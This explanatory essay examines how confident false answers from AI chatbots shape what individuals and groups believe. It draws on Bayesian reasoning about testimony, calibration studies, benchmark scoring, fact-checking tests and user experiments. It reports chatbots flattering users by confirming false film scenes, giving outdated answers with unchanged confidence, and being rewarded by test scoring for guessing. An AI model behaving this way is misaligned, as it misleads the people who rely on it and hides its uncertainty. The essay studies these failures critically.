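# How confident false statements by AI systems affect what groups of people believe

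## Learning from what others say, and from what AI systems say

Testimony is a statement offered as true, from which a hearer may learn something without checking it. Most human knowledge comes this way. Few people have measured the distance to the Moon or counted the votes in an election, yet many hold well-founded beliefs about both because somebody told them. Philosophers use the word more broadly than courts do. *The wisdom_of_crowds* (Klein, Cheong and colleagues, 2022) applies it to speech, writing and any other medium that carries information between sources, so a textbook and a rumor both count. Answers from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT now count as well.

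People have little choice about relying on testimony. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take up Hardwig's 1985 point that nobody has the time, mental capacity or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. What a group believes therefore depends heavily on whom its members trust, and also on how they correct that trust. A town whose residents all rely on one doctor will share that doctor's mistakes until someone notices that the treatments fail.

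Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify. Some hold that AI systems lack the justified beliefs and communicative intentions that a human speaker has. Marchal and colleagues set the dispute aside and study how the systems affect people, which seems the right choice for a question about what people come to believe. A false answer about a polling place can send a voter to the wrong building whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. The neutral word "testifier" covers any person or system that produces a statement, and leaves open whether the producer believes anything.

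### What one report should do to a belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.7 that a bridge is open would be only somewhat surprised to find it closed.

The reliability of a source is the probability that it says a claim is true when the claim is true, and false when the claim is false. A source with a reliability of 0.8 correctly labels 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Using one number is a simplification, because a source can make one kind of error much more often than the other, like a smoke alarm that never misses a fire but also goes off for burnt toast. Reliability can also vary by topic, so a chatbot may do well on chemistry and badly on candidates for county commissioner.

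Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a source is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. A well-calibrated source can still be unreliable. A source that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every claim is not very reliable, but hearers know how much to trust it. A source that is right 90% of the time and always sounds certain is more reliable but worse calibrated. The other 10% of its statements are confident falsehoods, meaning false statements made without any sign of the doubt that their chance of error calls for. Current AI systems still produce confident falsehoods.

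Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the credence that a hearer should have after a report. Write p for the hearer's credence beforehand (the "prior") and r for the reliability of the source. If the source says that the claim is true, then

new credence = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

The numerator is the chance that the claim is true and the source says it is true. The denominator adds to this the chance that the claim is false and the source says it is true.

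Suppose a driver has no idea whether the bridge is open, so that p is 0.5, and a witness of reliability 0.8 says that it is. Imagine a hundred such mornings. On fifty of them the bridge is open, and the witness says "open" on forty. On the other fifty it is closed, and the witness wrongly says "open" on ten. The driver therefore hears "open" fifty times, and it is correct on forty of those, so the new credence is 0.8. Now give the witness a reliability of 0.5, no better than a coin. The driver hears "open" on twenty-five mornings when it is true and twenty-five when it is false, and the credence stays where it was. (A witness of reliability 0.2 would be useful again, since "open" from such a person is good evidence that the bridge is closed.)

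The hearer's prior also matters, because a fairly reliable source reporting something unlikely should leave the hearer doubtful. If the driver had heard of repair work and started with a credence of 0.1, the same report from the witness of reliability 0.8 would raise it only to about 0.31.

To use the rule, the driver has to supply r, an estimate of the witness's reliability, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose the driver sets it at 0.95 when it is really 0.8. Starting from 0.5 each time, the driver ends up 0.95 confident in every report and expects one in twenty to be wrong, when in fact one in five is. Doing the arithmetic correctly doesn't fix this, so the driver needs some other way to correct the estimate. The driver can look at the bridge and compare what the witness said with what is true, which is outcome-based tracking. If the driver never learns the truth, the driver can only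 judge how well the witness's statements fit what the driver already believes, which is plausibility-based tracking.

A second witness helps if the two are independent, meaning that, given the truth, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Two independent witnesses of reliability 0.8 who both say "open" should raise the driver's confidence from 0.5 to about 0.94. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the driver's confidence should stay at 0.8. Klein and colleagues similarly note that gossip heard from two people seems better supported than gossip heard from one, until we learn that both heard it from the same person. Testimony often passes along chains like this, usually without any record of where it started.

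Klein and colleagues tried to measure how much people on Twitter hear from separate sources. They studied a network of 16,249 accounts linked by retweets about the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, and scored each account by how many sources it drew on and how many steps apart those sources were in the network. The maximum score was 25, and in the groups they examined, more than half of the accounts tended to score below 10. Retweeting is a rough stand-in for learning, and the researchers call their way of combining the two numbers arbitrary. Still, the result suggests that many people were getting their information from few or closely connected sources some years before chatbots came into wide use.

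### How a language model comes to produce a statement

Chatbots run on large language models. To build one, a developer has a program process an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predict which word or fragment of a word comes next. After each prediction, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the many numbers that determine its output. Further training on example answers, and on ratings of the model's own answers, makes the model respond to questions. During training, as Marchal and colleagues explain, the parameters come to store a great deal of information about the world, which users can retrieve by asking questions. Chatbots produce true and false sentences by the same procedure. The model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

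After a company releases a model, the weights ordinarily stay fixed. A user who points out an error may get an apology and a better answer, but the correction is stored only in that conversation, or in notes the system keeps for that user, and the next person to ask gets a model with the same weights. Search tools partly address this by adding text from web pages to the question, so the answer can include last week's news, although the weights still determine which parts of those pages the model uses. The company typically replaces the model after some months with a new version, which may get different things wrong.

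At one extreme is a fixed source, whose statements on a question do not change in response to evidence or to what others believe. Between releases, a model without search is close to a fixed source, apart from variation caused by random word choice. A model with search is further from one. A hearer trying to estimate r should be able to apply experience with one version to later questions of the same kind put to that version, because its weights are fixed, but a new version makes some of that experience out of date.

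### How many people ask

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). CTV News reported a figure of 900 million in late February. These totals include people who use ChatGPT only for other tasks, such as drafting emails or writing code, so they are an upper limit on how many people ask it for facts in a given week.

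In six countries, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 34% of people used a generative AI system weekly, up from 18% a year earlier. Seeking information had become the most common purpose, at 24%, more than double the share a year earlier. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about one in four adults uses chatbots daily, and that search and work are the most common uses. OpenAI has said that search usage in ChatGPT nearly tripled in a year.

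News is a much smaller part of this. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (June 2026) found that 10% of people across the countries surveyed used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% the year before. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use was higher among the youngest respondents (17%) than among the oldest (5%), and higher among people who follow the news closely.

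The same survey found that 20% of all respondents trusted news from AI chatbots. The share was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to use them, or using them may increase trust, and a survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Judging whether 44% is too high or too low would also require knowing how often the chatbots' answers are right.

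Across 27 countries, about 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. If everyone in the 4% is also in the 9%, somewhat under half of the people who use chatbots for news regularly look at the source. These answers are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that they may make respondents look better than they are. Those who did click were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn more about where it came from.

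Estimates of how many people use AI for civic questions depend a good deal on what the pollster asks. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) describes a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which found that 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 12% for information about how to vote. Three weeks later, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that only 8%, still millions of people, were using chatbots for information about the elections. The AP-NORC poll counted planned as well as actual use and asked about AI in general, while Pew asked about chatbots, which probably explains some of the gap.

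Of the people in the Pew Research Center survey who used chatbots for election information, 76% asked where candidates stood on the issues, and 71% asked whether things they had heard or read elsewhere were accurate. In the Reuters Institute survey, a third of those who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. So people often use chatbots to judge other sources. An error in such a judgment does more damage than an ordinary error, because it can lower a person's trust in a newspaper that had the story right.

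NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. Voters have the least information to check a chatbot's answers against in these races.

People who avoid chatbots can still encounter text written by AI. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles. Readers of those articles may not know that AI helped write them.

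### From one hearer to a group

Collective belief is the distribution of credences in a group. The average credence can summarize it, as can the consensus if the group reaches one, but an average can mislead. A group in which everyone has a credence of 0.5 has the same average as a group split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, but the two groups would behave very differently at a public meeting.

Robustness is how little a given amount of false testimony moves a group's collective belief away from the truth. Suppose a thousand people each give a true claim a credence of 0.7, and a chatbot tells two hundred of them that it is false. If those two hundred treat the chatbot as a source of reliability 0.8, Bayes' rule lowers their credence to about 0.37, and the average for the whole group falls from 0.70 to 0.63. If they treat its reliability as 0.6, their credence falls only to about 0.61 and the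 group's average to 0.68. The same falsehood reaches the same number of people in both cases, but the group is more robust in the second.

A group that gave no weight to chatbots' answers would never be misled by the false ones, but it would also learn nothing from the true ones. The group needs to match its trust to how reliable the source actually is, and the example leaves out most of what makes this hard. The two hundred will talk to the other eight hundred, and some people will ask the chatbot again and mistake its repeated answer for confirmation.

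How much confident falsehoods from AI systems matter therefore depends on three questions. How far do they change the beliefs of the person who reads the answer, and then of the group around that person? Can users find out how reliable a system is, when they seldom learn the truth about what they asked and the system changes every few months? Which of the assumptions behind ordinary trust in speakers fail when the speaker is a machine? People usually assume, for example, that someone who has heard good evidence against a claim will stop making it.

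## What it is to assert a falsehood confidently and not update

On 15 September 2026 the chatbot DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The example comes from tests by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, described in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. The answer was false, contained no sign of doubt, and had not changed despite weeks of news about the new prime minister. A system that gives answers with all three features asserts a falsehood confidently and does not update.

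Whether an answer is false depends on the facts when it is given, and the same sentence about Starmer was true in June. Whether the wording is too confident depends on the chance of error, so a tester has to collect many unhedged answers to similar questions and count the mistakes. Naming the capital of France needs no hedge because a mistake is unlikely. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, complained that chatbots answer in the same confident tone whether they are correct, out of date or describing something that hasn't happened yet. A system fails to revise an answer only if it had evidence it could have used, so a wrong forecast is not a failure to revise until the result is known.

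### Three ways of failing to revise

A system can defend a false answer after a user points out the mistake, even if the user links to an official page. The damage is limited to one conversation, but the person affected is someone who took the trouble to check.

A system's answers can also go out of date, because its weights stay fixed while the world changes. Full Fact asked five chatbots how much money asylum seekers in Britain receive. According to TRT Haber, some answers from Gemini and Claude presented a weekly rate of £8.86 as current. The rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025, more than a year before the tests began in mid-July 2026.

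A popular chatbot can also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas a person with a mistaken belief might pass it on to a few friends. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then asked each model every question three more times. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them all three times, while Claude Sonnet 5 made eight and repeated two as consistently. These numbers are small, but they show that some errors, including one about the origin of the ambulance, are stable.

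Other errors change from one attempt to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an older DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. In Full Fact's tests, several models said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, and on other days that it was 2022. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won. Asking twice can reveal an error that changes, but not one that stays the same.

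### Lies, bullshit, honest errors and flattery

On the usual definition, to lie is to assert something you believe is false, intending your hearers to believe it. A speaker can confidently assert a falsehood without that belief or that intention.

In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described bullshitters as speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever serves the purpose, and some of it may happen to be true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that a chatbot's true outputs are bullshit as well as its false ones, because a program built to produce convincing text has no concern for truth. They call this "soft" bullshit because it requires no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims. They are more tentative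 about whether chatbots produce "hard" bullshit, which does require that intention.

Indifference to truth describes the even tone of the answers better than it describes the systems that produce them. If a model's output were wholly indifferent to truth, its stated confidence would be no higher for true answers than for false ones. Meyer and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence in each answer as a number, and the number was usually much higher when the answer was right. So the models contain a good deal of information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong, but ordinary answers leave most of it out. This looks more like a student bluffing in an exam than a speaker with no interest in the facts.

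An honest error is one that a careful speaker could make on the evidence at hand and would drop on learning it was wrong. On 4 August Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526, but that total ran to 1 August, so the result wrongly included that day's arrivals. A clerk could easily make the same mistake, and it would be an honest error if the clerk presented the figure as a rough calculation and corrected it once somebody noticed.

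A sycophantic system gives in to the user, and the falsehood may start with the user. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, measured this with films and novels. They first asked chatbots about 1,000 popular films and then brought up "the scene with the Hitler reference", though they estimated that only about 12% of the films contain any such reference. GPT-5 confirmed the scene for 46% of the films, and for 68% after the user pressed the point again. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 8% and 9%.

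A user's remark is testimony too, and a system that knew nothing about a film should give it some weight. If the system starts with a credence of 0.12 and treats the user as a source of reliability 0.8, then by Bayes' rule it should end up at about 0.35, which is far too low to justify a vivid description of the scene. The user's second remark adds little, since it comes from the same person.

In their main experiment, Dutta and colleagues tested whether models would go along with false statements that they could identify as false. Each model wrote two true and two false statements about every film. In a separate step, it labeled such statements true or false, or answered "I don't know." Then a user mentioned the model's own false scenes as personal favorites. Gemini 2.5 Flash had labeled its own statements correctly 94% of the time when it gave a definite answer, yet it went along with the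 false scenes in 58.7% of cases. DeepSeek's model did so in 64.6%, GPT-5 in 13.3% and Grok 4 in 11.2%, while Claude Opus 4 rarely did. The results for novels were similar. The researchers had no independent answer key, so a few of the supposed falsehoods may have been real scenes. They also used another language model to grade the replies. The systems all date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so these percentages do not describe current systems.

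In a summary published by Stuff, one of the researchers begins by saying that an AI may uphold a false reply when a user challenges it with facts. But in the experiment the user supplied the falsehood and the systems accepted it, so the results provide no evidence about whether AI systems keep false answers when challenged. A single system can still abandon a correct answer because one user insists and keep giving an outdated answer to everybody else.

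### Hard cases

Suppose a chatbot answers "probably 2022, but this may be out of date" when the right year is 2025. The answer is false, but it includes a warning. If the chatbot's answers with "probably" in them are right about as often as the word implies, this one is not a confident falsehood. But the hedge has to vary with the risk of error. ChatGPT shows all its users a notice that it can make mistakes, which doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt because it is the same for good and bad ones.

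Even a refusal can contain a confident falsehood. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist, where the right response is to decline. Its researchers read 64 responses in which models had declined. Of these, 23 also made specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those 23 contained something wrong or invented. It is therefore better to apply the definition to single claims than to whole answers.

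A model can make a true claim by luck. If it has no information about somebody's birthday but correctly guesses 30 September, it has asserted no falsehood and the user gains a true belief. The user may also trust the model too much, since guessing this way produces about 364 wrong dates for every right one. A correct answer can also become wrong over time. A model with Starmer stored in its weights gave the right answer until July 2026, and would have passed a test in June, but gave the wrong answer afterwards even though the model had not changed.

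The hardest case is a system that apologizes and then repeats the error. The apology counts as a revision within a conversation if the later answers use the correction, but not for the next user. Anyone who says that a system does not update therefore has to specify which users and what period they mean. Published corrections make it possible to test for updating across users. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots gave misinformation about fake content and false claims then circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had written about them. Full Fact asked about claims that were already misleading people, so its examples show that chatbots can repeat errors after a correction is published, but not how often they do so with ordinary questions.

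### Why training and scoring reward a guess

It would be natural to blame errors in the training text. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model would produce falsehoods even if the text contained none. Their proof uses a simpler task, in which the model has to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones, with half of the sample from each group. A language model can do this because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible erroneous ones, and let the model count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/E. If m is the share of the sample that the model sorts wrongly, then

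error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here δ is a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match the training text, and ordinary training keeps it small.

Suppose a model has to name a person's birthday, and the date appears nowhere in the text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no reason to prefer any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as erroneous, which is wrong for the valid half of the sample, so m is 0.5. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, as expected from blind guessing. The same reasoning applies to any fact that follows no pattern.

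For such facts, the researchers derived a rule of thumb that a newly trained model can be expected to get wrong at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, the model can be expected to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because capitals appear many times. Rarity doesn't explain every error, however. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although real references tend to appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

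None of this forces a chatbot to name a date, because "I don't know" is also a valid output. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger impossibility result alongside Kalai's. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. But a system that doesn't know everything could still decline most of the questions it can't answer.

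Developers train models to decline to answer, with some success. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The cautious model declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other model guesses on all 40 and gets 10 right, so it scores 70 despite giving 30 false answers. If the test subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the cautious model would still score 60, but the guesser would score 40.

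The size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines when a guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of L points and a probability q of being right, a guess gains q points on average and loses (1 − q) × L, so it is worthwhile only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% confidence for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points, and 90% for nine points. With no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than not answering.

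On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Only one of ten influential tests that researchers examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Companies choose training methods partly by these scores.

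The people who rate answers during training can also encourage confident falsehoods. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which helps explain sycophancy.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed an "open rubric", in which each test question states the penalty for a wrong answer so the model can adjust how readily it guesses. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer trying to top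 a ranking would have dropped it. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too.

The same experiment showed that those models were overconfident. When the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. The researchers acknowledge that people seldom tell a chatbot how serious an error would be. A model that declines sensibly in a test with stated penalties might still guess when someone asks an ordinary question.

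### How often current systems err

Tests that penalize wrong answers are becoming more common. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The questions are deliberately hard, and the models answer them without searching the web. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that in November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. In a later listing, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

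That is a large improvement in about a year, though much of the guessing remains. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the listing, at 68%. That accuracy and its score of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three.

Artificial Analysis calls that last proportion the hallucination rate, and it can be misleading on its own. In an earlier Artificial Analysis listing, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined almost everything it couldn't answer. Such a model seldom misleads anyone but isn't much use. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found the same trade-off in models that are now old. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had equal knowledge of its subjects, but Llama declined more often and gave false answers 30%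 of the time, compared with 59% for Gemma. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions.

In *HalluHard* (2026), which tests models over several turns of conversation, models declined to answer far more often when a question called for a short answer than when it called for a long one. Many everyday questions call for long answers. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.2 decline more often and DeepSeek's models decline less often.

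Accuracy on news is harder to measure, because the truth changes and testers choose difficult questions. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the share of false answers in these tests rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, partly because chatbots in 2024 had declined most questions about news and politics. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. Some prompts in the 2025 tests were worded as if the false claim were true, and others were designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards, so the rate for a neutral question from an ordinary user could be much lower.

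Chatbots did better in a newer test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and the chatbots did surprisingly well, in NPR's words. But spotting known propaganda may be easier than getting ordinary details right, because fact-checkers have often already dealt with it.

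The startup Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that they got ordinary details wrong. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Even a long answer counted if it had a single error, and Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, whose mistakes would affect these figures. The study also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that holds up, readers who use polish to judge whether an answer is accurate will do worse than readers who ignore it.

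The Starmer answer came from the tests closest to everyday use. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. The recurring faults were presenting old figures as current and applying rules from one part of the United Kingdom to the whole country. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but asking them daily showed that a model could be right one day and wrong the next with no change in tone.

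### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Researchers usually measure calibration by asking a model for the probability that each of its answers is correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and registered their analysis plan in advance. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. These models are now old, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, as psychologists have known people to be since the 1970s.

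One of their tests isolates difficulty. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at which that person will die and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. Life tables supply the real probability. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34%, while the real figure was under 10%. Overall, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for models built to reason before answering and 15 for the others.

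The trivia study by Meyer and colleagues used models from 2026. DeepSeek Flash was right on 91% of the questions, and its stated confidence was off by about 3 percentage points on average. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 92% and about 5 points. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. A reader who could see the stated confidence for each answer would have a good idea of which answers to check, but in an ordinary conversation readers don't see it unless they think to ask.

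The numbers are also somewhat unreliable. When the researchers kept each answer fixed and reworded only the request for a probability, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed the 80% confidence threshold. They also found that the answer key had marked several correct answers as wrong. Until they fixed these errors, the models looked less accurate and more overconfident than they were. Other calibration studies may have the same problem.

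The results for longer texts were less reassuring. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about the lives of 20 people, with a probability for each, and the researchers compared them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and left 12 undecided. The model's average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. Five false claims are too few to estimate a rate, but a reader who checked only the claims with a probability below 80% could easily have missed most of them.

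## How far one confident false answer moves a person

A false answer from a chatbot can change a person in three ways. They may adopt the claim and repeat it when asked. They may become more confident, even in an answer they would have given anyway. And if they would have said "I don't know", which psychologists call suspending judgment, they may now give an answer. These effects often occur together but cause different harm. Someone who is unsure of a wrong date they have picked up will drop it on seeing a better source, while someone who is sure of it has no reason to look for one.

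### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some people could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so the model was almost always wrong. They did this because it is sensible to follow good advice, so a fall in "I don't know" answers would have been hard to interpret if the model had usually been right.

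In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers and new participants. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 3%.

Later experiments put money at stake. In one with 843 people, half earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They were reminded of these rules at every question. The table gives the results; the share of wrong answers was calculated by subtraction.

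| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With no money at stake, access to AI increased wrong answers by 47 percentage points. "I don't know" answers fell by 30 points and right answers by 17. The fall in right answers is more surprising, because it means some people gave up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the model's wrong one.

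Putting money at stake restored some of the accuracy. People asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and their right answers rose from 11% to 16%. They also said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that money would increase "I don't know" answers, but less so among people with access to AI. The increase was about as large with AI (6 points) as without it (9 points). In a previous experiment, which explained the payment rule only once at the start, money had no clear effect on how often people said "I don't know".

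Under this payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The same threshold applies to an AI model in a test that subtracts one point for each error. People without AI came close to meeting this threshold, since 46% of the answers they gave were right, compared with 17% for people who had AI available. On these averages, a person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

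The effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. With no money at stake, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, and the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%.

Ten cents is not much, and people taking a survey for a base payment of 30 pence may not have cared whether they were right. They may also have taken the offer of AI help as a sign that the researchers expected an answer. All six questions were about films, though the researchers see no reason why the effect should be limited to that subject. They also point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the AI is usually right.

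### Growing more confident

Marcoccia and colleagues also asked the 812 participants in one of the experiments with money to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 30 and got 28% of the questions right. People with AI had an average confidence of 76 but got only 10% right. Their confidence was almost the same with money at stake, averaging 74.

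Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. That may be true, but the rise in confidence could explain the result by itself. Suppose someone answers only when at least 50% confident. If a chatbot's answer raises that person's confidence from 30% to 76%, they will stop saying "I don't know" even though their threshold is still 50%. A warning that lowered people's confidence in the chatbot would lead them to say "I don't know" again if the rise in confidence explains the result, but might not if their threshold has fallen.

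People's confidence rose less in experiments where the AI was right about half the time. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind and the right one takes some thought. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

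People who worked alone were 65% confident on average and got 46% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot were 77% confident and got about 51% right, averaged across puzzles with right and wrong advice. Both groups were overconfident, and access to the chatbot widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 19 points to about 26. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment that asked about confidence after every puzzle, the answers people felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be right, so their confidence was somewhat useful for deciding which answers to check. But on average they were about as confident when the advice was wrong as when it was right.

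### How often people adopt the answer

People in Shaw and Nave's first experiment opened the AI chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some of those who "followed" the wrong advice had probably made the same mistake already. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right, compared with 71% when the available advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, wrong advice lowered their accuracy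 by about 27 percentage points and right advice raised it by about 46.

People rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, but they were poor at telling the two apart. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice was 12% under time pressure and 20% without it. When the advice was right, accuracy was 71% under time pressure and 80% without it, so even hurried users did far better than people working alone.

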